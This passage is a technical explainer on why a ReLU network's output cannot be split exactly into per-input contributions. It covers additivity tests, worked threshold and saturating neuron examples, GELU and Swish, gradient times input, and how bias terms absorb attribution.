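# Why a ReLU network's output cannot be split exactly into a contribution from each input

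## What it means to split a network's score among its inputs

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and computes one or more output numbers. Feature attribution is the attempt to divide one of those outputs among the inputs, so that each pixel (or word, or blood-test result) gets a number for how much it contributed. For some models, the formula shows these contributions directly. For most neural networks, no exact division exists, in a sense that needs careful definition, but researchers have developed methods that still assign each input a number.

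### A linear score

The easy case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. Take one with two inputs:

score = 3 + 2x1 − x2

If x1 is 4 and x2 is 1, the score is 3 + 8 − 1 = 10. The first input contributes 8 and the second contributes −1. The 3 doesn't depend on the inputs, so it belongs to neither. People who debug linear models regularly multiply each coefficient by its input in this way, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, a study of how people walk, gives this transparency as one of the main reasons scientists use linear models so widely.

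An input's contribution is different from its coefficient. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments, where the capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. A dollar in the second investment earns far more, but someone who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first. The coefficients show where the next dollar would earn the most. Attribution methods are mostly meant to measure how much of the total came from each input.

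People split a network's score among its inputs mainly to find out what a prediction was based on and whether that basis was sensible. In the best-known case, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, used attributions to draw heatmaps of the pixels behind an image classifier's decisions. On horse photographs, the heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over a source tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Accuracy tests tend to miss this reliance on accidental patterns, because the test pictures often contain the same patterns as the training pictures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes that point and cites a pneumonia detector that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays. Kauffmann, Dippel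 and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found that a model pretrained on X-rays represented pairs of COVID scans as similar because both carried text annotations.

A heatmap alone is weaker evidence than these stories suggest. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it partly predicted the label. In the second it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test pictures for all of these networks, including those trained without watermarks. The presence of the watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variance in the importance assigned to that area, while whether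 it had been informative during training explained at most 3%. The horse result doesn't rest on heatmaps alone, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened the classifier's decision, and adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

### Neurons, gates and layers

A neuron first applies a linear model to its inputs. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, sums the products, and adds another number, the bias. The result is the pre-activation, written z. The neuron then applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to z and outputs the result. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives essentially this definition. Without the activation function, a large network could do no more than a single linear model, because a linear function of linear functions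 is still linear.

One of the most popular activation functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Suppose the linear score from before is a neuron's pre-activation, z. With x1 = 4 and x2 = 1, z is 10 and the neuron outputs 10. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 9, z is 3 + 2 − 9 = −4 and the neuron outputs 0.

In *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) write ReLU as a product, ReLU(z) = gate × z, where the gate is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. After training, the weights are the same for every input to the network, but the gates can change from one input to the next. Since z is a sum over all of the neuron's inputs, they jointly determine whether its gate is on. Most of the difficulty with attribution in ReLU networks comes from this dependence of the gates on the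 inputs.

Neurons in a network are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one. The simplest network has one layer, and Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, writes its output as a weighted sum of neurons that all receive the same inputs. Deeper networks have more layers between the inputs and the output. In a classifier, the last layer produces one number per class, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities. The number that an attribution method explains, here called the score, is usually a class's value before the softmax. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use this convention in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The choice matters in practice because a class's probability after the softmax also changes when another class's value changes.

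The gradient is a list of slopes, one per input. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient of 3 + 2x1 − x2 is (2, −1) everywhere. The gradient of ReLU(3 + 2x1 − x2) is (2, −1) where the gate is on and (0, 0) where it is off.

### Attribution, baseline and completeness

An attribution is the number that a method assigns to one input as its contribution to the score. Sundararajan and colleagues define it relative to a baseline, a comparison input that represents the absence of the features. They argue that people assign blame to a cause by implicitly comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. They suggest a black picture as the baseline for images and a vector of zeros for text.

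Even the linear example needs a baseline. Giving x1 a contribution of 8 means comparing x1 = 4 with x1 = 0. If x1 were a measurement whose ordinary value is 1, it would make more sense to compare with 1, and the contribution would be 2 × (4 − 1) = 6. Sarpong and Commey list several common baselines, including all zeros, the average of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image. They claim that every attribution method makes assumptions like the choice of baseline, and that studies should report the ones they make.

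Completeness means that the attributions add up to the score minus the score at the baseline. In the linear example with a baseline of (0, 0), the baseline score is 3, and the attributions 8 and −1 add up to 7, which is 10 − 3. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness matters most when the score is used as a quantity, such as an insurance premium computed from credit data, and less when only the top label counts.

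### Three demands on a split

Adding up is a weak requirement. Anyone can cut a number into parts: 10 is 5 + 5, and it is also 1,000 − 990. What matters is what the parts have to do, and there are three demands that are easy to run together:

- (a) The parts add up to the score, apart from a constant such as the baseline score.
- (b) Each part depends on its own input alone.
- (c) The parts predict the effect of removing inputs. Setting any group of inputs to their baseline values lowers the score by the sum of that group's parts.

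The linear model meets all of them. Its parts, 8 and −1, and the constant 3 add up to the score, 10. The part for x1 stays 8 whatever the value of x2. Setting x1 to zero lowers the score by 8, to 2. Setting x2 to zero raises it by 1, to 11, and setting both to zero lowers it by 7, to 3.

Worse splits of the same score are easy to find. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) warns that a split can add up to the score without being unique or meaningful. Its counterexample divides the whole score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Here that gives x1 about 8.89 and x2 about 1.11. These add up to the score, but x2 gets positive credit even though it lowers the score. Worse, if x2 rises from 1 to 5, x1's share drops to about 3.69 although x1 has not changed.

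Bach and colleagues prefer to give each input its own term plus an equal share of the bias, which makes the parts 9.5 and 0.5. These add up to 10, and each depends only on its own input. But they don't match the effect of removing an input. If x2's part did, setting x2 to zero would lower the score by 0.5. The score rises by 1 instead, because the bias doesn't change.

To meet all three demands, a model must be additive, but it need not be linear. An additive function equals a constant plus a sum of functions of one input each. For example, x1² + |x2| is additive, but x1 × x2 is not. Demands (a) and (b), taken together at every input, define additivity. An additive model also meets demand (c) if each part is the change in its own term from the baseline, because setting x1 to its baseline value changes only the x1 term.

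The converse also holds. Suppose that at every input the parts correctly predict the effect of every removal. If we remove everything except x1, the remaining score is the baseline score plus x1's part. The network computes that score from x1 and fixed baseline values, so x1's part cannot depend on any other input. The same is true of every other part. Removing all the inputs at once shows that the original score is the baseline score plus the sum of the parts. A score therefore has a split that meets all three demands exactly when it is additive.

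The product x1 × x2, Sarpong and Commey's running example, cannot be split exactly between its inputs. At x1 = x2 = 1, with a baseline of (0, 0), removing either input lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each input's contribution would have to be 1. These contributions add up to 2, but removing both inputs lowers the score by only 1. Giving each input a contribution of one half corrects the total, but then neither contribution matches the drop from removing that input alone.

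Ancona and colleagues formalized the removal demand as a property they call Sensitivity-n, which holds when the attributions in every group of n inputs add up to the change in score from removing that group. When n is the total number of inputs, this is completeness. They compared five attribution methods and proved that all five satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. Intuitively, the property is hard to satisfy for every n because ten inputs, for example, form 1,023 non-empty groups, and just ten attributions would have to add up to the right change in score for each group.

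A photograph with half its pixels blacked out may look like nothing in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score could drop for that reason alone. This is a fair objection to testing attributions by removing inputs. But dropping the removal demand doesn't make an exact split possible, because the score must already be additive if the parts add up to it and each part depends only on its own input.

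A ReLU network can meet the first requirement, that the terms add up to the output, without meeting the second, that each term depend only on its own input. For networks without biases, Lakshminarayanan and Singh write the output as a sum over paths. Each path runs from one input through one neuron in each layer to the output, and contributes the input's value multiplied by all the weights and gates along the path. Grouping the paths by their starting input gives one term per input, and these terms add up exactly to the output. But the gates in x1's term depend on x2 and the other inputs, and even a single ReLU neuron with two inputs is enough to make the score non-additive. Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values still assign one number to each input, mostly by preserving the sum and dropping the other requirements.

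## Why a single ReLU with two inputs has no exact split

### Two small neurons

Two small neurons are enough to show the problem. Each receives two inputs, x1 and x2, and the baseline for both is (0, 0):

threshold neuron = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

saturating neuron = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

The threshold neuron outputs 0 until its inputs add up to more than 1, and then it outputs the excess. At (2, 1) it outputs 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. The saturating neuron's output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then it stays at 1. Strictly speaking, this is a ReLU neuron followed by an output layer that flips its sign and adds 1. At (1, 1) the pre-activation inside the ReLU is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the gate is off and the output is 1. The example comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which introduced the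 attribution method DeepLIFT.

Both neurons output 0 at the baseline, so complete attributions would have to add up to 2 for the threshold neuron and to 1 for the saturating one. The effects of removing inputs don't add up to these numbers:

| | Threshold neuron at (2, 1) | Saturating neuron at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 1 |
| Drop when x1 is set to 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Drop when x2 is set to 0 | 1 | 0 |
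| Sum of these two drops | 3 | 0 |
| Drop when both are set to 0 | 2 | 1 |

In the threshold neuron, x2 alone can't exceed the threshold, so removing x1 reduces the output from 2 to 0. Removing x2 leaves an output of 2 − 1 = 1. The two drops add up to 3, which is more than the original output of 2. In the saturating neuron, either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1, so removing just one changes nothing. Measured this way, each input contributes 0, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

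Adding inputs to the baseline gives different numbers again. In the threshold neuron, x1 alone produces 1 and x2 alone produces 0. In the saturating neuron, each input alone produces 1. The effect of x1 on the threshold neuron is therefore 2 if x2 is present and 1 if it is absent, and the neuron's formula gives no reason to prefer either.

### A four-point test for additivity

These mismatches are symptoms of non-additivity, which has a simple test. Suppose a score f is additive, so that f(x1, x2) = c + g(x1) + h(x2). Pick two values of x1, called a and a′, and two values of x2, called b and b′. Moving x2 from b′ to b changes the score by h(b) − h(b′), whatever the value of x1. The change is therefore the same at x1 = a as at x1 = a′, which means that

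f(a, b) − f(a, b′) − f(a′, b) + f(a′, b′) = 0

Conversely, suppose this holds for all values. Setting a′ and b′ to 0 and rearranging gives f(a, b) = f(a, 0) + f(0, b) − f(0, 0), which is a function of a plus a function of b plus a constant. So a score with two inputs is additive exactly when it passes the test for all values, and a single failure rules out additivity.

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, describe the test geometrically. The four input points are the corners of a rectangle, and the score at each corner is a height above it. The expression is zero exactly when a single plane passes through all four heights. The test compares only values of the function, so it also works where there is no derivative, such as at 0 for ReLU, where the graph has a kink. *Interaction Decomposition of prediction function* (2024) uses differences of this kind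 to extend the idea of a zero mixed derivative to non-differentiable functions.

Restricting both inputs to 0 and 1 makes the test easy to carry out:

| x1 | x2 | Threshold neuron | Saturating neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The threshold neuron gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, and the saturating neuron gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Both results are nonzero, so neither neuron is additive, and neither has a split that meets all three demands.

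When a′ and b′ are the baseline values, the test value also measures exactly how far the removal effects are from adding up, because it equals the sum of the two single drops minus the drop from removing both inputs. This difference is 3 − 2 = +1 for the threshold neuron at (2, 1) and 0 − 1 = −1 for the saturating neuron at (1, 1). It is a joint term, which belongs to the pair of inputs rather than to either one alone.

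On these 0/1 inputs, the threshold neuron computes a logical AND and the saturating neuron a logical OR. Both patterns appear in research on language models. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses experiments that overwrite one internal component's output with its value on a different prompt. Overwriting either of two components breaks the model's answer if they feed an AND, but has no effect if they feed an OR, because the other component is still intact. A realistic case of OR is a backup attention head, which becomes active when researchers disable the component that normally does the job. Such backups tend to be partial. In one measurement the paper cites, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so a removal experiment would still detect the original component but understate its importance.

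Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add the case where the components' effects simply sum, which they call an ADDER. They derive that removing components from a working run finds every part of an AND but can miss parts of an OR, while restoring components in a corrupted run finds every part of an OR but can miss parts of an AND. Both methods find every part of an ADDER.

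### The proof for any weights

The failure doesn't depend on the particular weights in these examples, or on ReLU. Take a neuron s(w1x1 + w2x2 + b) with a smooth activation function s. Its slope in x1 is w1s′(z), where z is the pre-activation. As x2 changes, that slope changes at the rate

w1 × w2 × s″(z)

In an additive function, the slope in x1 can't depend on x2, so the mixed second derivative is zero everywhere. *Optimal value functions for weakly coupled systems* (2011) gives a short proof of the converse: integrating the mixed derivative over x2 and then over x1 gives the four-term difference, so if the derivative is zero everywhere, the difference is too.

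If both weights are nonzero, z takes every value as the inputs vary, so the neuron is additive only if s″ is zero everywhere, which makes s a straight line. The curvature that lets a network do more than a linear model therefore rules out the split.

Squaring shows the leftover most plainly. *Learning Interpretable Tumor Microenvironment Representations by Fitting Pan-Cancer Cell State–Niche Correlation* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this example for a model that predicts a cell's state from messages sent by neighboring cells. If the model adds two messages, m1 and m2, and squares the sum, the output is m1² + m2² + 2m1m2. The first two terms each come from one sender, but the last depends on both, and there is no unique way to divide it between them.

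ReLU needs separate treatment because its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Anyone who checked the mixed derivative at a few points would probably miss the kink and conclude that the neuron was additive. The four-point test shows that it is not. Let p be the lowest pre-activation among the corners of a rectangle of inputs. Moving from that corner along one side raises the pre-activation by d1, and moving along the other raises it by d2. Both increases are positive because both weights are nonzero. The four corners then have pre-activations p, p + d1, p + d2 and p + d1 + d2.

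If p is at least 0, the neuron is linear on the whole rectangle and passes the test. If the highest pre-activation is 0 or less, the neuron outputs 0 everywhere on the rectangle and passes again. The interesting case is a rectangle with the lowest corner below zero and the highest above it:

- If both middle corners are above zero, the test is off by −p.
- If only one of them is, the test is off by the smaller of d1 and d2.
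- If neither is, the test is off by p + d1 + d2.

All of these are positive, so the neuron fails the test in every case. The kink is the line where z = 0, and it is slanted because both weights are nonzero. The neuron therefore fails the test on any rectangle whose interior the kink crosses. For the threshold neuron on 0/1 inputs, p is −1 and both steps are 1, so z is 0 at the middle corners and the test is off by −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, as before.

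A ReLU with more than two inputs has no exact split either, as long as at least two of them have nonzero weights. If we hold all the inputs fixed except two with nonzero weights, the weighted values of the fixed inputs add to the bias, and the same argument applies to the two that vary.

The strength of the interaction between the two inputs depends mostly on the smaller weight. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) fitted the best quadratic function to ReLU(w1x1 + w2x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and measured the coefficient of x1x2. When both weights are 1, the coefficient is 0.6. In general, it is between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller weight in magnitude. So a neuron with one tiny weight is nearly, but not exactly, additive.

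### GELU and Swish

Many newer networks use smooth functions similar to ReLU. GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. Swish, from *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), multiplies z by 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), where β is a constant or is learned in training. In *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, Rossi (2026) groups ReLU, GELU and Swish with β = 1 as functions that multiply z by the probability that it exceeds a random threshold. ReLU's threshold is always 0, so the multiplier is either 0 or 1. The threshold varies for GELU and Swish, so their multiplier rises gradually as z increases.

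A gradual gate still depends on all the inputs. Rossi gives the slope of GELU as Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ is the bell-shaped normal density. Differentiating once more gives

GELU″(z) = (2 − z²) × φ(z)

GELU's second derivative is zero only at z = ±√2. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) shows that the second derivative of Swish also has just two zeros. For β = 1 they are at about ±2.4. A GELU or Swish neuron with two nonzero weights therefore isn't additive on any region, however small, whereas a ReLU neuron is additive on each side of its kink.

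The failure is milder at the kink for GELU and Swish, because their curvature is spread out. If GELU replaces ReLU in the threshold neuron, the test on 0/1 inputs gives GELU(1) + GELU(−1). *Exactness at Inference* (2026) derives a formula for such sums, which gives about 0.68 here, compared with 1 for ReLU. Swish with β = 1 gives about 0.46. At β = 0, Swish is z/2, which is additive, and as β grows it approaches ReLU.

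In practice, most pre-activations may fall in the curved part of the activation function. Rossi trained small vision and language models with a simplified gate that is closed below about −1.25, open above 1.25, and rises linearly in between. Rossi chose this width to match GELU's curvature at zero. Across five experiments, between 79% and 95% of pre-activations fell in the transition zone, where the activation function is quadratic and every pair of inputs with nonzero weights interacts. The models were small and the gate only resembles GELU's, so the percentages may not hold for large models.

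### When a split does exist

The proof for ReLU assumes that the inputs can move z across zero. If they can't, the gate never switches and the neuron is additive on the inputs considered. For example, if x1 and x2 are always at least 1, the threshold neuron is x1 + x2 − 1. But the inputs considered must include those created by removing an input. The baseline (0, 0) turns this neuron's gate off, so comparing with the baseline crosses the kink even if the gate is on for every real data point.

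A neuron with only one nonzero weight is also additive. ReLU(w1x1 + b) has a kink, but it depends only on x1. A sum of any number of such neurons, some for x1 and some for x2, is still additive, even though it can be a complicated function of each input.

Finally, kinks can cancel. Tsang and colleagues, in the 2017 paper, point out that

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

The two example neurons are such a pair. With z = x1 + x2 − 1, the threshold neuron is ReLU(z) and the saturating neuron is 1 − ReLU(−z), so their sum is 1 + z, or x1 + x2. Their test values, +1 and −1, cancel. A network that adds the two neurons therefore has an exact split, although neither neuron has one alone. GELU and Swish cancel in the same way, because their gate values at z and −z add up to 1.

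Tsang and colleagues consider exact cancellation highly unlikely in practice, since random fluctuations keep the weights from matching perfectly. The geometry also makes it unlikely, because kinks on different lines can't cancel. A small rectangle around a point on just one of the lines isolates that kink. So for a network with a single layer of ReLU neurons to be additive, every slanted kink must be cancelled by one of exactly opposite strength on exactly the same line. Approximate cancellation is more plausible. If the second output weight is −0.9 instead of −1, the pair equals 0.9z + 0.1 × ReLU(z), which is non-additive but only a tenth as strongly as a single neuron. A trained network could therefore be closer to additive than its individual neurons suggest.

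### What further layers add

In a single layer, two inputs interact only through neurons that receive both of them. With more layers, an input can also change the effect of inputs that it never meets in the first layer. Suppose a second neuron receives the threshold neuron's output, with a weight of −1, along with a new input x3:

u = ReLU(x3 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1))

If g1 is the gate of the threshold neuron and g2 the gate of the second neuron, this is

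u = g2 × (x3 − g1 × (x1 + x2 − 1))

At (2, 1, 3) both gates are on, u is 3 − 2 = 1, and the term containing x1 is −2. If x3 drops to 1, the second pre-activation becomes 1 − 2 = −1, g2 turns off, and the x1 term disappears. This happens although x1, x2 and the first gate are unchanged and x3 isn't an input to the first neuron.

The interaction between x1 and x2 now depends on x3. On 0/1 inputs with x3 = 0, u is always 0, so x1 and x2 pass the four-point test. With x3 = 1, u is 1 unless x1 and x2 are both 1, and the test gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. No single ReLU neuron can produce this pattern, because outputting 1 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) requires zero weights on x1 and x2, which would make the output 1 at (1, 1) too.

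The kinks also change shape in the second layer. A first-layer neuron switches along a straight line if it has two inputs, or along a flat surface if it has more. The second neuron here switches along the bent surface x3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes depth as feeding one piecewise-linear map into another, so that the number of linear regions can grow rapidly.

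Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, write out this dependence for networks of any depth. The overall coefficient of x1 contains gates from every hidden layer, as in Lakshminarayanan and Singh's sum over paths.

A network with an additive first layer can still have a non-additive output. ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) is additive, but if the next neuron subtracts 1 from this sum and applies another ReLU, the result for non-negative inputs is the threshold neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1). Tsang and colleagues proved in 2017 that inputs can interact only if they all feed, directly or through other neurons, into a common hidden neuron. The weighted sum at the end of the network doesn't create interactions.

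Xiao and colleagues describe the same mixing in networks that pass messages between cells. After the first round, a message from one neighbor contains information from that neighbor's neighbors, and information from one cell can arrive by several routes. If every step were linear, one could still multiply the weights along each route and add the products for each source cell. But with a ReLU at each step, the gates along one cell's routes depend on messages from other cells.

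## Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation

### Freezing the gates

If we run a ReLU network on one input, record which gates are on, and keep the gates fixed when the inputs change, each neuron either always passes on its pre-activation or always outputs 0. The network is then a linear function of its inputs plus a constant. Its score equals the original network's at the recorded input and throughout the linear region around it, which is the set of inputs on which every gate in the original network keeps its recorded state.

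Unlike the real network's score, the frozen network's score can be split exactly into contributions from the inputs and biases. It is Lakshminarayanan and Singh's sum over paths, with additional paths starting at each bias. Each additional path contributes the bias's value times the weights and gates along it.

In the two-layer example u = ReLU(x3 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)), both gates are on at (2, 1, 3), so the frozen network is x3 − x1 − x2 + 1. The parts are −2 for x1, −1 for x2, 3 for x3 and 1 for the first neuron's bias, and they add up to the output, 1. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) gives the same sum in matrix form, with one term for the input and one for each layer's biases.

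A deep network can have exponentially many paths, but nobody has to list them. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, point out that backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, does the whole sum in one backward pass. It works because of the product rule. If a neuron's output is g × z, with g the gate, then

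slope of g × z in x1 = g × (slope of z in x1) + z × (slope of g in x1)

The gate is a step function of z, so its slope is 0 everywhere except at the step. The second term therefore disappears, leaving the slope of the frozen neuron. The same happens in every layer, so the gradient of a ReLU network is the list of its frozen coefficients. Multiplying each coefficient by its input gives the attribution method called gradient times input.

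The inputs' effect on the gates would also appear in the second term. Ignoring this effect is correct for a tiny change in the input, because no gate switches. Removing an input is usually a larger change, so it can switch gates.

Chu and colleagues built an interpretation method, OpenBox, on the frozen form. It computes the coefficients and the constant in closed form, and they call the result exact and consistent because every input in a linear region gets the same linear function. That is true of the coefficients, but they don't determine how the score changes when removing an input takes the network into another region.

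### Networks without biases

Without biases, gradient times input always adds up to the score. The proof takes a few lines. For any positive k, ReLU(kz) = k × ReLU(z), because multiplying z by a positive number doesn't change its sign. If no layer adds a bias, the factor k passes through the whole network:

f(kx) = k × f(x)

Let k = 1 + e, with e very small. The left side is then f(x) + e × (gradient · x), where the dot means multiplying each slope by its input and adding the results. The right side is f(x) + e × f(x). Comparing them gives

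f(x) = gradient · x

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove it this way in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*.

Even without biases, a ReLU network's output can't always be split exactly into a contribution from each input. The neuron ReLU(x1 − x2) is an example. At (2, 1) it outputs 1 and its gradient is (1, −1), so gradient times input attributes 2 to x1 and −1 to x2, which add up to 1. But setting x1 to 0 makes the pre-activation −1, which turns the gate off, and the output falls by 1, not by the 2 attributed to x1. The attribution to x1 also depends on x2. If x2 rises from 1 to 3 while x1 stays at 2, the gate turns off and the attribution to x1 drops from 2 to 0.

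The contributions still add up to the output because scaling all the inputs toward zero at the same rate never switches a gate in a network without biases. The frozen network therefore matches the original network along the entire line from x to the origin, and it correctly predicts the effect of removing all the inputs at once. Removing x1 alone moves the input off that line, and then gates can switch. Some researchers train networks without biases to get this exact sum, as in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021).

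### A term for every bias

Most networks do have biases, and for them f(kx) = k × f(x) is false. Srinivas and Fleuret repair the identity with a standard trick. They treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so the previous result applies to it, and

f(x) = (gradient in the inputs · inputs) + (gradient in the biases · biases)

Srinivas and Fleuret call the two lists of terms together the full gradient. The identity is exact and contains one term for each bias in the network. Some of these biases are easy to overlook, such as the constants added by batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations using averages collected in training. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these constants are often much larger than the explicit biases.

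The identity extends to smooth activation functions with an extra bias term. Near a pre-activation z, the function is approximately its slope at z times its input, plus a constant that counts as the extra bias. This constant is 0 for ReLU. For GELU at z = 1, the output is about 0.84 and the slope is about 1.08, so the constant is about −0.24. Unlike an ordinary bias, this constant changes with z.

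### Saturation and thresholds

Here is what gradient times input gives for the two example neurons:

| | Threshold neuron at (2, 1) | Saturating neuron at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Part for x1 | 2 | 0 |
| Part for x2 | 1 | 0 |
| Left to the biases | −1 | 1 |

In the threshold neuron, each input's part equals the drop in output from removing that input alone, because neither removal takes the pre-activation below zero. The sum of the parts is larger than the drop from removing both inputs.

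The saturating neuron is the more troubling case. Its output is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), yet gradient times input assigns zero to both inputs at (1, 1). Shrikumar and colleagues use it to argue that a neuron can signal something meaningful where its gradient is zero. In an earlier version of their work, *Not Just A Black Box* (2016), Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues trained a network to detect DNA sequences containing two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, where either pattern alone counted as negative. In the sequence they show, gradient times input missed GATA altogether. This is a single example chosen by the developers of a competing method, but it is the kind of failure we would expect from the saturating neuron example.

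Srinivas and Fleuret discuss a saturating neuron with one input, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), at x = 2. The full gradient assigns 1 to the outer bias and 0 to both the inner bias and x. They don't consider this result wrong, and they prefer it to those of baseline methods, which depend on the baseline the user picks.

Their answer accounts for the whole output, but it attributes part of the inputs' effect to the biases. Unlike the bias of a linear model, the biases of a ReLU network make contributions that change with the input. At (0, 0), the saturating neuron's outer bias contributes 1 and its inner bias contributes −1, so the output is 0. At (1, 1), the gate is off and the inner bias contributes nothing. The output rose from 0 to 1 because the inputs switched off the inner bias's contribution. The threshold neuron's bias likewise contributes 0 at the baseline and −1 at (2, 1).

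A result in the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) suggests how much information the bias part of a network's output can contain. Using only that part, a network still classified more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test pictures correctly. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of equal size, so constant scores would be right 1% of the time. The additional accuracy must come from the gates, which depend on the picture and determine which biases reach the output.

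Gibaru and Nyiri applied gradient times input to VGG-16, a widely used ReLU network for classifying photographs, and found that on average 92% of the score went to the biases across 200 pictures. About half of the relevance on the pixels was negative, and the sign alternated from one pixel to the next, so most of it cancelled. They then blurred small patches of each picture, once starting with the highest-ranked patches and once with the lowest-ranked, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves. A good ranking produces a large gap. The gap was 0.053 for gradient times input, barely better than −0.001 for a random map, and 0.431 for a relevance rule that uses only positive contributions.

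Gradients also cause jumps. Shrikumar and colleagues' 2017 paper illustrates this with one ReLU whose bias is −10:

ReLU(x − 10)

While x is below 10, the output and the contributions of x and the bias are all 0. When x reaches 10.01, the output rises to only 0.01, but gradient times input assigns 10.01 to x and −10 to the bias. In the threshold neuron, the contributions of the two inputs jump from (0, 0) to about (0.5, 0.5) as the inputs cross the threshold at (0.5, 0.5), and the bias's contribution jumps from 0 to −1.

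Gibaru and Nyiri derive the size of the jump in a deep network. When a neuron switches on, the part of the score assigned to an input changes by the input's value, times the weights and gates on its paths to that neuron, times the slope of the score with respect to that neuron's output. These changes add up to zero over all inputs and biases. The jump's size depends on the size of the contributions that cancel at the threshold, and taking a smaller step across the threshold doesn't reduce it.

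They also added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs, which changed VGG-16's score by a median of 0.000005. The noise switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLU gates, along with 2,785 choices in its max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest value in each small window. The gradient-times-input map changed by 1.5%, and maps from three other rules changed by about 0.1% or less. So the jumps do occur in a full-size network, but at this level of noise they don't change the maps much. The 92% left to the biases seems to me the bigger problem.

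### Who should get the bias

If the bias terms carry information about the input, there is a case for assigning them back to the inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret do this approximately with a method called FullGrad. An image network applies the same small filter at every position, so each bias term has a place in the image and can be drawn as a map. FullGrad adds these maps to the one for gradient times input. When Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the pixels ranked least important, FullGrad's choices changed VGG-16's output less than those of the four other methods they tried. But FullGrad takes absolute values before adding, so the map no longer adds up to the score. They also report that this version did worse on a test where the sign of the evidence matters.

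Another option is to share the bias equally among the inputs, as Bach and colleagues do in the linear example, but this gives credit to inputs that had nothing to do with the bias. *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) makes a more careful proposal. It covers transformers, the networks behind language models, that use ReLU. If the attention weights and normalization factors are treated as constants, the score is a sum of input terms and bias terms. The paper treats part of the bias term as a prior guess, such as a language model's tendency to begin a sentence with "The". The rest of the bias term depends on the inputs, and the paper aims to return that part to them.

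The rule applies at each ReLU, where the pre-activation already has a part for each input and a part for the biases. It assigns the biases ReLU(bias part), which is what the ReLU would output from the biases alone. It divides the rest of the ReLU's output among the inputs in proportion to their parts of the pre-activation.

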